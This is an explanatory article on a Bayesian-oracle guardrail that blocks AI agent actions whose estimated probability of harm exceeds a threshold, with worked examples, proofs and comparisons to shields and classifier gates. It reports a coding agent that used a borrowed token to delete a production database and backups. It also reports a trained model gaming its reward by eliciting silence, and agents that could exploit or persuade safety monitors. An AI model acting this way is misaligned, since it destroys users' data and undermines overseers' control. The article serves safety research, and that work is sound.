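# Blocking an AI agent's actions with a cautious Bayesian estimate of harm

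## What the guardrail does and the ideas it rests on

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that acts on a user's behalf by editing files, running commands and calling outside services. A guardrail checks an action the agent proposes, along with the current state and the history behind it, and either allows the action or blocks it. In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and six co-authors described a guardrail that bases this decision on an estimated probability of harm. The estimate comes from a component called a Bayesian oracle, which maintains many competing theories of the world, weights each by how well it explains the data so far, and calculates the probability of harm if the agent goes ahead.

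An accident in April 2026 shows the kind of action such a gate would have to catch. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, was using a coding agent. The agent was working in a staging environment, a test version of the software where mistakes should not affect customers. When it ran into a credential problem, it took an access token from an unrelated file and used it to delete a block of cloud storage tied to the live database. That single command erased the customer data and the backups in nine seconds. The machine-written summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists the outage as 30 hours. The cloud provider later said it had restored the data.

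With a guardrail in place, the agent would have proposed the deletion instead of carrying it out. The oracle would have estimated the probability of harm, say 0.45, from the command and its context (a test environment, a borrowed token, a storage block of uncertain ownership). If the operator had set the harm threshold C at 0.05 beforehand, the gate would have blocked the command before it reached the cloud provider, because the estimate exceeds C. A request to read the storage settings might have scored 0.001 and gone through. These figures are invented, but Bengio and his co-authors studied this arrangement of agent, oracle and gate.

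Similar guardrails already exist. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its ordinary interface, includes a guardrail that receives the user's instruction, the state of the screen and a candidate action. The guardrail labels the action as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. If it blocks the action, the agent gets a short explanation and proposes another action from the same state. This guardrail relies on one verdict from one prompted language model, whereas Bengio's proposal explicitly weighs all the theories that the data don't rule out.

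### Why the check happens at run time

Developers mostly try to establish that an AI system is safe by testing it before release. Testing can expose faults that someone can fix, but a pass shows only that the system is safe on the input tested, unless there is reason to think untested inputs resemble it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper co-written by Bengio, notes that evaluators spent months on ChatGPT, yet users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release.

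The same paper considers a more favourable case, in which a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in. One may conclude that the car probably fails less than once in a million miles. This is a little generous, because a car that fails once per million miles on average still has about a 37 per cent chance of driving a million miles without a failure. The larger problem is that the inference holds only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may behave more aggressively around automated cars once they are used to them. An AI system that many people use will also tend to make conditions differ from those in which its developers tested it.

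In an August 2024 blog post, *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio calls such tests "spot checks" and adds that a system might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. He still wants the law to require tests. They measure an AI's general risk through special cases, and he argues that one could also measure the risk of each case as it comes up. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) expect this to be easier because the set of possible inputs is astronomical, while the safety of one answer to one question is more likely to be tractable. They describe the procedure as rejection sampling. The agent draws a candidate action, and if the probability of harm is too high, the guardrail discards it and the agent draws again from the remaining actions.

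With checking at run time, testers no longer have to foresee every situation, but the oracle has to produce a sound estimate in situations nobody foresaw. A change in conditions that makes old test results worthless can also make a careless estimate wrong. This is why much of the proposal concerns how the oracle should handle uncertainty.

### Theories, evidence and Bayes' rule

A *theory*, written τ, is a complete probabilistic hypothesis about how the observations arise. For an agent that moves from state to state, one observation might be the present state, the action taken, the next state and the reward received. A theory would then give the probability of each next state after each action. It also assigns a probability of harm to every action in every context. Harm, written H, is 1 if the safety specification is violated and 0 if it is not. The *true theory*, τ*, is the unknown theory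 that generates the data.

The oracle begins with a *prior*, P(τ), the weight it gives each theory before any data arrive. Once it has data D, it asks how probable those data were according to each theory. This is the *likelihood*, P(D | τ). Bayes' rule combines the two into the *posterior*, the weight of each theory after the data:

P(τ | D) = P(τ) × P(D | τ) ÷ Σ [ P(τ′) × P(D | τ′) ]

The sum runs over all the theories under consideration and makes the posterior weights add up to one. Theories that gave the observed data a high probability gain weight, and the others lose weight.

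A case like that of PocketOS can illustrate this with two theories. The first is that only the test environment uses the storage block, and the second is that the live database shares it. Test and live systems are normally kept apart, so suppose the first theory starts with a weight of 0.9 and the second with 0.1. The oracle then receives evidence that data flowed steadily into the block overnight, when no developer was working. The probability of this is 0.1 under the first theory and 0.8 under the second, since customers making bookings would produce such a flow.

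| Theory | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Harm probability of deleting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test storage only | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Shared with live database | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.95 |

Dividing 0.09 and 0.08 by their sum, 0.17, gives posteriors of about 0.53 and 0.47. Weighting each theory's harm probability by its posterior gives 0.53 × 0.01 + 0.47 × 0.95, or about 0.45, the figure used above. Averaging in this way is one rule for combining theories, and more cautious rules exist. Before the overnight traffic was discovered, the same calculation gave about 0.10, already twice the threshold of 0.05, even though the harmless theory was then nine times as probable as the other.

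The harmless theory is still the most probable one after the update, so a system that kept only its most probable theory would put the probability of harm at 0.01 and allow the deletion. When its user demanded an explanation, the PocketOS agent produced text that included the words "I guessed instead of verifying". Such text is weak evidence of what happened inside the model, but acting on a single best guess is the failure that the Bayesian approach aims to prevent. The approach can prevent it here only if the theory of shared storage is on the list.

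### Chance and ignorance

The figure of 0.45 combines two kinds of uncertainty. The first, which statisticians call aleatoric, is chance within a theory. Even if the live database shares the storage, the deletion has a 5 per cent probability of doing no harm, perhaps because a recent copy exists elsewhere. The second, called epistemic, is ignorance about which theory is right.

Averaging the harm estimates from different theories hides how much the theories disagree. Suppose there are two theories of equal weight and two possible actions. The first action has a 0.10 probability of harm under both theories. The second has a probability of zero under one theory and 0.20 under the other. The average is 0.10 for both actions, but learning which theory is true would change the estimate only for the second action, to either zero or 0.20. Someone who worries about having the wrong theory therefore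 has a reason to treat the two actions differently, and the more cautious rules for combining theories build on that reason.

Enough data often removes the ignorance, but only where the theories predict different data. Suppose the agent then reads and writes a thousand files in the disputed storage, and both theories give each result the same probability. The theories keep their weights of 0.53 and 0.47, and the thousand observations give the oracle no information about the deletion, because the theories disagree about an action that nobody has tried.

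Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, a blog post of February 2024, draws on the theory of causality to argue that, in general, more than one explanation can fit the same data. If two quantities rise and fall together, the first may cause the second or the second may cause the first, and passive observation may never show which. The two explanations predict different results when someone intervenes to change one of the quantities. An agent's action is an intervention, so explanations that fit the data equally well can disagree about the effects of the action the guardrail has to judge. Bengio argues that standard training methods tend to settle on one explanation and ignore others that fit equally well, because their objective doesn't require them to do otherwise. The resulting system can be confidently wrong, and the error could concern something catastrophic.

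Bengio had used an example in an earlier talk, *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*. A robot stands before two doors, and two theories agree with everything it has seen. Under the first theory, the left door leads to people dying and the right door leads to cake. Under the second, the left door leads to cake and the right door to nothing. A robot that picks one theory at random and goes for the cake has a one-in-four chance of killing people, because half the time it picks the theory that recommends the left door, and half of those times that theory is false. A robot that considers both theories takes the right door, where neither predicts any harm. This is easy with two theories, but Bengio wanted to know how to do the same when their number is exponentially large.

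### Where the proposal came from and what it aims at

That talk, from a workshop in December 2023, described a simple gate that computes the probability of something bad given the context, the proposed action and all the data, and blocks the action if the probability exceeds a threshold. The February 2024 post turned the idea into a research programme. In it, Bengio imagines hypotheses as computer programs, with shorter programs receiving more prior weight, and proposes a stricter rule that the AI should not take an action if any hypothesis that the data leave plausible predicts it would cause major harm. The rule assumes that the correct hypothesis is among the plausible ones, so if a search finds no plausible hypothesis that predicts harm, the correct one does not predict it either. In practice the search would be approximate, so the assurance would fall short of certainty.

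The August 2024 paper sets out the programme's mathematics. It defines the guardrail formally, proves under stated assumptions that certain cautious estimates bound the true probability of harm, and tests the resulting rules in a toy simulation small enough for exact calculation. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) published it in the proceedings of the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) in July 2025.

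The paper places its proposal within guaranteed safe AI, a wider scheme that Dalrymple and colleagues had set out a few months earlier. Such a system has three parts. A *world model* describes how the AI's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* checks the AI against the specification, relative to the world model, and yields a quantitative guarantee. In the Bayesian proposal, the posterior over theories serves as the world model, the harm variable H as the specification, and the guardrail as the verifier. For each action, the guardrail compares a bound on the probability of harm with the acceptable level.

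In this scheme, a "guarantee" can be a formal proof that the system will meet the specification on every input, which is the strongest kind, an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that converges on the right value as computing power grows. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and hold that strong guarantees need level 8 or above. A sound bound on the probability of failure is level 9, and probabilistic inference that converges only in the limit is level 6. The guardrail would seem to belong near level 9 if its posteriors were exact, although its bound holds only with some probability. It looks closer to level 6 when a neural network approximates the posteriors. Matt MacDermott, one of the paper's co-authors, has described the ambition as "a safety case involving proofs" more than a formal proof of safety. A safety case is a structured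 argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use, and some steps in this one would be theorems while others would rest on evidence and judgement.

The oracle is the least proven part of the method. Bengio and colleagues assume an oracle that can infer a posterior over theories and report the probability of harm under each, and they ask what could safely be done with it. The open problems they list include computing the posteriors efficiently, turning a specification in ordinary language into a variable with probabilities, and correcting for the errors of a learned estimator, which the agent might discover and exploit. MacDermott expected readers to object that obtaining the oracle is the hard part, and he agreed. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from LawZero, the research organisation that Bengio founded,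 describes how one might train such a predictor. It includes a gate that withholds an answer when releasing it would raise the predicted odds of harm too far above the odds if no answer were given.

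## From many theories to one harm estimate

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the problem of combining theories with an imagined committee of "wise" humans. Each member holds a different theory of the world, and all the theories fit the available data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. To judge an action, the committee could average its members' harm probabilities, which amounts to a vote with equal weights. This works if most members agree with the member who is right, but they may outvote that member.

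Suppose the probability of harm is 0.001 under nine of ten equally weighted theories and 0.40 under the tenth. The average is 0.041, so a threshold of 0.05 would allow the action. If the tenth theory is correct, the true probability is about ten times the average. More computing power wouldn't help, because the average is calculated correctly. In the seminar abstract *Bayesian oracles and safety bounds*, Bengio asks what can go wrong even with a perfect posterior, and gives the example of a true theory that is a "minority voice" about harm.

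The committee could instead act on the highest probability that any member gives. Since one member is right, the true probability can't exceed that figure. But a single member who expects disaster from everything would stop the committee from approving anything. Real theories also differ in how well they fit the data. A workable rule therefore has to take minority theories into account but drop those that the evidence has nearly ruled out.

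### Four rules

Let x stand for the proposed action and its context, and P(H = 1 | x, τ, D) for the probability of harm under theory τ given the data D. Each rule below reduces these probabilities to one number, which the guardrail compares with the harm threshold C.

Rule 1, the best guess, uses the most plausible theory and ignores the others:

estimate = P(H = 1 | x, τ̂, D), where τ̂ is the theory with the highest P(τ | D)

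Rule 2 is the posterior average:

estimate = Σ [ P(τ | D) × P(H = 1 | x, τ, D) ]

Rule 3, the product rule, multiplies each theory's posterior by its harm probability and picks the theory with the largest product:

estimate = P(H = 1 | x, τ̃, D), where τ̃ is the theory with the highest P(τ | D) × P(H = 1 | x, τ, D)

The product serves only to pick the theory. The estimate is that theory's harm probability, not weighted by its posterior, so a theory with a modest posterior can determine the outcome.

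Rule 4, the plausible-set rule, settles which theories count as plausible before it looks at harm. It ranks the theories by posterior, and the theory in position n belongs to the plausible set if

P(τₙ | D) ≥ α × [ P(τ₁ | D) + … + P(τₙ | D) ]

estimate = the highest P(H = 1 | x, τ, D) among the theories in the set

The theory that gives this highest figure is called the cautious theory. The plausible set comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022), a paper on machines that learn by imitating a demonstrator. The set always has at least one member, even when thousands of theories share the weight and none has much of it, because the rule compares the top theory only with itself. The set is also finite for any α above zero, even if the oracle considers infinitely many theories.

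### One example through all four

Suppose an agent proposes to delete a folder of old log files to free some space. The oracle has three theories about who uses the files, with made-up figures:

| Theory | Posterior | Harm probability | Posterior × harm | Posterior ÷ weight ranked so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the files | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 | 1.00 |
| A monthly report reads them | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.26 |
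| The billing system reads them | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

With a threshold of 0.05, the rules disagree about the deletion:

| Rule | Estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Best guess | 0.001 | admit |
| 2. Posterior average | 0.0357 | admit |
| 3. Product rule | 0.60 | block |
| 4. Plausible set, α = 0.1 | 0.02 | admit |
| 4. Plausible set, α = 0.04 | 0.60 | block |

The average is the sum of the products, 0.0007 + 0.005 + 0.03. The billing theory contributes most of the total, but its low weight keeps the total under the threshold. The product rule selects the billing theory because its product is the largest, and returns its full harm probability of 0.60. For the plausible-set rule, the last column of the first table shows the largest α at which each theory is included. The billing theory is included only if α is 0.05 or less, so a cut-off of 0.1 excludes it and a cut-off of 0.04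 includes it.

At α = 0.1 the plausible-set rule gives 0.02, which is lower than the average of 0.0357. With a threshold of 0.03, the average would block the deletion and the plausible-set rule would allow it. The rule can give a lower estimate because it ignores theories outside the set, which the average still counts. If α is above 0.26, only the top theory remains and the rule gives the same answer as the best guess. In the simulation by Bengio and colleagues, a guardrail with α close to 1 rarely blocked anything. The rule is cautious only if the operator chooses a small enough α.

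The product rule has no such setting. The posterior weight a theory needs under this rule depends on how much harm it predicts, whereas the plausible-set rule admits or excludes a theory regardless of the harm it predicts. The product rule keeps selecting the billing theory as long as its product exceeds the monthly-report theory's 0.005. Because the billing theory predicts a harm probability of 0.60, it needs a weight of only about 0.008. A theory that predicted a harm probability of 0.03 would need a weight of about 0.17.

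Both of these rules are sensitive to how finely the list divides the theories. Suppose the oracle replaces the billing theory with ten versions that differ in some small detail, such as the day invoices go out, each with a posterior of 0.005. The average stays at 0.0357, since the ten weights still add up to 0.05. But each version now has a product of only 0.003, so the product rule picks the monthly-report theory and returns 0.02. The plausible-set rule with α = 0.04 drops all ten versions and also returns 0.02. The guardrail now allows the deletion under both rules, although the evidence about the files hasn't changed. A realistic list would contain vast numbers of near-duplicates, so a value of α that looks strict for three theories could be lax for a million.

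### Averaging against caution

Averaging is the right policy for someone who trusts the prior. Suppose harm is a loss of 20 units and blocking an action is a loss of 1 unit, whether or not the action would have done harm. Admitting the deletion then has an expected loss of 20 × 0.0357, or about 0.71, which is less than the loss from blocking it. If harm is a loss of L and a block is a loss of B, admitting has the lower expected loss whenever the average is below B ÷ L. A threshold of 0.05 therefore suits an operator who regards harm as 20 times as bad as a blocked action. A rule that departs from the average will sometimes pick the option with the higher expected loss.

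The average is also calibrated when the true theory is drawn from the prior. If we repeatedly drew a true theory, generated data from it and calculated the average, harm would follow in 3.57 per cent of the cases where the average was 0.0357. Out of 1,000 cases like the example, nobody would use the files in 700, a monthly report would read them in 250, and the billing system would read them in 50. The expected numbers of harmful deletions would be 0.7, 5 and 30, for a total of 35.7, or 3.57 per cent of the cases.

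Thirty of those 36 fall in the 50 cases where the billing system reads the files. But a company has only one billing system, which either reads the files or doesn't. If it does, the probability of harm is 0.60 every time the question comes up, so the average of 0.0357 is not an upper limit. Dividing the average by the posterior of the true theory would give an upper limit, because the true theory's product is one of the terms in the sum. In this case the limit would be 0.71. But nobody can do the division without knowing which theory is true. The product rule and the plausible-set rule are meant to provide a limit that holds whichever theory is true, and under certain assumptions they do.

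A defender of averaging can reply that the threshold should reflect how serious the harm is. If losing the billing files would ruin the company, the operator should treat harm as 100 times as bad as a block and set C at 0.01, and the average would then be high enough to block the deletion. This is a good reply as long as the weights are right. But if the prior weight of the billing theory should have been twice as high, the average rises to about 0.063 after rescaling, which is enough to block the deletion even at the original threshold of 0.05. Two analysts whose priors for an obscure theory differ by a factor of two could therefore reach opposite verdicts from the same data.

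The product rule would give both analysts 0.60. The estimate would stay there until someone cut the billing theory's weight to less than a sixth of its value, and then it would drop straight to 0.02. So the cautious rules still depend on the prior. Moderate errors in the prior don't affect their estimates, but a large enough error changes them abruptly, whereas the average shifts a little with every change.

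Blocking the deletion in all 1,000 cases would prevent about 36 harmful deletions but also stop about 964 harmless ones. An operator who trusts the weights and considers a harmful deletion 20 times as bad as a blocked harmless one would do better to allow the deletion. Blocking is easier to justify if the harm is irreversible. When a backup can repair the damage in an hour, an operator can accept some losses and expect them to even out over many actions. A loss that closes the company leaves no later actions to make up for it, and it doesn't help that the deletion would have been safe under the other theories.

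### A trusted person's possible behaviour

A related problem arises when a Bayesian average is used to predict what a trusted person might do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines a common safeguard in reinforcement learning, where developers train a system by rewarding it. Rewards rarely capture everything the developers want, so a system that pursues them too hard can behave badly. To prevent this, developers penalise the system for straying from a *base policy*, a model that predicts what people would do. They measure how far the system strays by the *KL divergence*, which is large when the system often takes actions to which the base policy assigns very low probability.

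A system can stay close to the base policy without staying close to the people it imitates, because the base policy only approximates them. Suppose a trusted person would never take a certain action, but the base policy, having limited data, gives it a probability of 0.001. A system that also takes the action with probability 0.001 matches the base policy exactly, so the penalty is zero. But its divergence from the person is infinite, because it sometimes does what the person never would.

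Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an imitator that averages over all computable theories of the person, with more prior weight on those that a short program can express. Suppose some event E occurs for the first time. The system can then switch to a policy that earns nearly the highest possible reward, and its divergence from the imitator stays below

[ d + K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) ] ÷ log 2

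Here K is the length of the shortest program that computes or recognises the thing in brackets, U is the system's goal, v is the level of reward it aims for, ξ is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far, and d is a small constant. If the goal and the event are simple, a modest allowance lets the system do almost anything the reward favours. The bound does not depend on how safely the person behaves.

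For each theory of the person, the proof constructs a twin that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts reward-seeking behaviour. The twin's program is Δ bits longer, so its prior weight is at least 2^−Δ times the original's, which is about a thousandth when Δ is ten. Since E has never happened, no past observation can lower the twin's weight relative to the original's, just as a thousand file operations could not separate the two theories about the PocketOS storage. The imitator therefore has to give some weight to behaviour the person would never show, and the system can exploit that weight.

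As training data grows, some simple events stop being new because they have already occurred, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this helps extremely slowly. They compare the problem to that of self-driving car companies, which have enormous datasets but still keep encountering road conditions that are not in them.

They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an openly available language model. One copy played a student. The teacher was a second system, trained by reinforcement learning to get positive-sounding replies from the student while staying close to Mixtral's own predictions. It learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and reliably earned half the maximum reward. The first few silent turns used up much of the teacher's allowed divergence from Mixtral's predictions, but further silence used almost none, since Mixtral by then predicted more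 of the same. Another language model compared transcripts and preferred the untrained teacher in 85 to 89 per cent of pairs.

This supports part of the theory, because the teacher steered its base policy into silence, a simple pattern that people would rarely show. Even under the tighter of the two allowances, Cohen and colleagues doubt that one in 22,000 conversations in the training data looks like that. But Mixtral is not an explicit Bayesian imitator, and silence was simple for reasons unrelated to the reward. The experiment therefore didn't test the claim that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple in general.

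Cohen and colleagues describe their remedy as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The imitator uses the same plausible set as rule 4 and gives each action the lowest probability that any theory of the person in the set assigns to it. It takes the minimum rather than the maximum because a lower probability here permits less, which is more cautious. If the true theory of the person is in the set, a system that stays close to this imitator can't do anything the person would never do.

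When the plausible theories disagree, these minimum probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a human for help. An earlier theorem implies that such requests become rare over time. The remedy has no experimental support so far, because nobody knows how to compute the minimum for a large model. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but the paper expresses reluctance to recommend one where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant theories.

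A harm gate based on the average doesn't necessarily fail in the same way. In the theorem, the average forecasts a person's behaviour, and a system that isn't that person uses the forecast as a limit on what it may do. A harm average estimates what the proposed action will do, whoever proposes it. If the oracle's average is exact and the agent knows nothing that the oracle doesn't, searching for actions with low estimates doesn't improve the agent's chances of doing harm unnoticed, at least on average over truths drawn from the prior. The argument about novelty still applies, because the true theory may be one of an untested minority that predict harm.

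### Maxmin utility, shields and classifiers

Economists had a rule for acting on the worst of several probability estimates long before this work. Suppose a bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from an urn is red, and the urn holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Someone who considers every mixture possible, including one with no red balls, might value the bet at its worst case, which is zero. *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) gives the general rule, which is to choose the option whose lowest expected utility over a set of probability distributions is highest. The paper proves that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms, including an aversion to uncertainty, behaves as if following this rule for some set of distributions.

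If harm has a utility of −1 and everything else has a utility of 0, the maxmin value of an action is the plausible-set estimate with a minus sign. But Gilboa and Schmeidler's set expresses a person's attitude and is inferred from that person's choices, whereas the plausible set comes from a prior, the data and α, and changes as evidence comes in. Maxmin also weighs benefits against harms, so it could favour the deletion despite a worst-case harm probability of 0.60 if the benefits were large enough. The guardrail considers only harm, so it blocks any action over the threshold, whatever the benefits.

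In robotics and game-playing, the method most similar to the guardrail is the *probabilistic shield*. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, 2018) build one from a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible states, the actions and the probability of each next state. They observe the other moving agents to learn how they behave, and include that behaviour in the model. For each action, a program then calculates the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state if the system acts as safely as possible afterwards. They tested the shield on the arcade game Pac-Man and on simulated warehouse robots.

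The shield compares each action with the safest one available. It allows an action if s × its risk is no greater than the lowest risk, where s is a strictness setting between 0 and 1. With s = 0.1 and a lowest risk of 0.001, it allows any action with a risk of up to 0.01. If every action has a risk of at least 0.10, the same setting allows all of them, although the operator can raise s in such cases. The shield always leaves at least one action, whereas a guardrail with a fixed threshold C can block them all. In the simulation by Bengio and colleagues, the episode ended when this happened.

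The shield's calculations are exact for its model, and as Jansen and colleagues point out, their validity depends only on the quality of that model. In the terms used here, the shield has a single theory and treats it as true. Bengio and colleagues name this as the main contrast with their own bounds, which don't require knowledge of the true model. Newer work on shielding also starts from less knowledge. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the shield's model is learned from experience. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) covers the case where the system must learn from recorded data.

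Most of the gates that companies now put in front of commercial agents have no explicit theories. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from the AI company Anthropic, describes one such gate for the company's coding agent. Some actions, such as reading files, pass automatically. For the rest, a language model receives the user's messages, the agent's commands, and a list of things to block, and gives a quick yes or no. If it flags a command, it reviews the same material again with step-by-step reasoning. The gate withholds the agent's own explanations from this model so that the agent can't persuade it to approve a command.

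The quick check alone blocked 8.5 per cent of ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. Adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4 per cent. On 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the quick check missed 6.6 per cent and the full process missed 17 per cent. With so few cases, the full process's true miss rate could plausibly be 10 or 30 per cent. In August 2026 the company made the gate the default for most individual and team customers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which the gate stopped 89 per cent of planted dangerous commands, while paid human testers stopped 13.6 per cent. It adds that the gate doesn't eliminate risk.

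These error rates are a good reason to prefer the gate to a tired human, but like other test results, they don't establish an upper limit on the probability that the next command does harm. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a set of proposed code changes, had not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A Bayesian gate could treat "the user consented" and "the user did not consent" as two theories. Under a cautious rule, it would block the command as long as the second theory remained plausible, but it would also block many commands that users had approved.

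## What is proved about the true probability of harm

Bengio and colleagues prove that two of the rules can give an upper bound on the true probability of harm. The product rule eventually gives one when the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The plausible-set rule gives one that holds from the start, with a probability that depends on the choice of α, when each observation may depend on everything before it, including the agent's own actions. Both results assume that the true theory is on the oracle's list with a prior weight above zero (realizability) and that the oracle calculates its posteriors exactly.

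### Independent draws

An auditor who picks records at random from a large, unchanging archive collects independent data from a fixed distribution. Statisticians call such data i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed"). A theory then only has to describe a single draw. The list of theories must be countable, so that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, and no two theories on it may describe the same distribution. Under these conditions, Proposition 3.1 establishes that, with probability one:

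- the posterior of the true theory tends to 1, and that of every other theory tends to 0;
- after some finite number of observations, N, the true theory has the highest posterior and never loses the lead.

Proposition 3.3, which concerns harm, follows in a few lines. Let w* be the posterior of the true theory and h* the probability of harm it assigns to the proposed action. Let w̃ and h̃ be the same quantities for the theory that the product rule picks. Since the rule picks the largest product,

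w̃ × h̃ ≥ w* × h*

After N observations no theory outweighs the true one, so w* ≥ w̃. Replacing w̃ with w* on the left can only make that side larger:

w* × h̃ ≥ w* × h*

Dividing by w* gives h̃ ≥ h*. From then on, the estimate for every action is at least as high as the true probability of harm.

The best-guess rule would do just as well at that stage. Once the true theory leads, it is the best guess, and its harm probability is exactly right. The product rule has its advantage earlier, while a false theory may still be ahead. Rearranging the first inequality gives

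h̃ ≥ h* × (w* ÷ w̃)

If the product rule picks a false theory that has four times the weight of the true one, its estimate is still at least a quarter of the true probability. The best guess has no such lower bound and could be zero.

N is finite, but nobody knows how large it is. Calculating it would require knowing which theory is true and how closely its rivals resemble it, and even then N would vary with the observations drawn. The data also don't show when that point has passed. A theory that has led for a thousand observations may still be false, and the true theory may overtake it later.

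### How fast the evidence accumulates

Each observation z multiplies the odds of the true theory against a rival by the ratio of the probabilities the two theories gave to z. The logarithms of these factors add up over time. Their average, when the observations come from the true theory, is the KL divergence of the true theory from the rival:

D(τ* ‖ τ) = Σ P(z | τ*) × log [ P(z | τ*) ÷ P(z | τ) ]

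The sum runs over all possible observations. It is zero if the two theories describe the same distribution and positive otherwise. Developers use the same measure to keep a system close to its base policy.

In the PocketOS illustration, the probability of overnight traffic was 0.8 if the live database shared the storage and 0.1 if only the test environment used it. Suppose the storage is shared and the nights are independent. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.8 × log 8 + 0.2 × log (0.2 ÷ 0.9), or about 1.36 per night. A typical night therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the truth by about 3.9. The odds start at 1 to 9 and pass 1,000 to 1 after about seven typical nights.

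A rival that puts the probability of traffic at 0.79 instead of 0.8 is much harder to reject, because the divergence is only about 0.0003 per night. Even if the two theories start with equal weight, reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 against the rival takes about 22,600 nights, or 62 years. A long list of theories will contain many rivals this close. Bengio and colleagues give no general rate of convergence, but they note that one could derive a rate if the logarithms of the factors had variances below some common limit for all theories.

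### Why the theories must be countable and distinct

The proof of Proposition 3.1 relies on a theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949. Suppose the true theory is drawn at random from the prior and then generates the data. Doob proved that, under very general conditions, the posterior concentrates on the true theory with probability one. This may fail for some theories, but their total prior weight is zero. Miller (2018), in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*, acknowledges these possible exceptions as a limitation, though he considers the theorem an easy way to show that a posterior converges almost everywhere.

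For a countable list, the limitation doesn't matter, because a theory with a prior weight above zero can't belong to a group whose total weight is zero, and so can't be one of the exceptions. This argument fails if the probability of overnight traffic could be any number between 0 and 1. A smooth prior over that range gives each exact value a weight of zero, so the true value might be an exception. A 1965 theorem by Lorraine Schwartz covers many such cases. *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (Miller, 2019) explains that the theorem guarantees convergence for every true value if the prior puts some weight on the distributions close to the true one in KL divergence and a further technical condition holds.

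The requirement that theories be distinct matters more in practice. Suppose two theories predict the same observations and differ only about harm. The first has a weight of 0.9 and gives an action a harm probability of 0.01. The second is true, has a weight of 0.1, and gives the action a harm probability of 0.08. The products are 0.009 and 0.008, so the product rule picks the false theory and returns 0.01. More data can't change this, because every observation has the same probability under both theories. With a threshold of 0.05, the guardrail would keep allowing the action, although its true probability of harm is 0.08.

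Proposition 3.3 therefore protects against an error about harm only if the error also shows up in what the oracle observes, as it does in the overnight traffic of the PocketOS illustration.

### When the agent's actions shape the data

An agent's observations are rarely independent draws. It may open one file because of what it found in another, and people change their behaviour in response to what it does. Bengio and colleagues therefore let a theory assign probabilities to whole sequences of observations, so the next observation can depend on the entire history. The list of theories must still be countable, but theories on it may now make identical predictions.

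A drawback of this generality is that the posterior probability of the true theory may never approach 1. But it is unlikely to fall far below its prior probability, which is enough to bound harm. The proof adapts one from Cohen and colleagues' 2022 paper on imitation, where the theories describe how a human demonstrator chooses actions.

It starts with the inverse of the true theory's posterior:

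W = 1 ÷ P(τ* | D)

W is 10 when the true theory has a posterior of 0.1, and it rises as that posterior falls. By Lemma 4.1, W is a *supermartingale*, which means that its expected next value, given everything so far, is never higher than its present value. If the two are always equal, the quantity is a *martingale*.

The PocketOS figures show this at work. Suppose again that the storage is shared. This theory starts with a weight of 0.1, so W is 10. One night of observation has two possible results:

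| Result | True probability | New posterior of the true theory | New W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.8 | 0.08 ÷ 0.17 = 0.471 | 2.125 |
| No traffic | 0.2 | 0.02 ÷ 0.83 = 0.024 | 41.5 |

The expected new value of W is 0.8 × 2.125 + 0.2 × 41.5, which is exactly 10. A quiet night would badly mislead the oracle, but quiet nights are rare enough under the true theory that the expected value does not change.

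The same thing happens with any list of theories. Let wⱼ be the present weight of theory j and Pⱼ(z) the probability it gives to the next observation z, with an asterisk for the true theory. By Bayes' rule, the new value of W after observing z is

[ Σⱼ wⱼ × Pⱼ(z) ] ÷ [ w* × P*(z) ]

To get the expected value, multiply this by P*(z), the probability that z occurs, and add up the results for all possible z. The factor P*(z) cancels, which leaves

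(1 ÷ w*) × Σⱼ wⱼ × Σ_z Pⱼ(z)

Each theory's probabilities add up to one, as do the weights, so the result is 1 ÷ w*, the current value of W. The expected value is lower if a false theory allows an observation that the true theory rules out, because the sum then omits that observation. For example, if traffic were certain under the true theory, W would fall from 10 to 1.9 after one night.

### A share that nobody can expect to profit from

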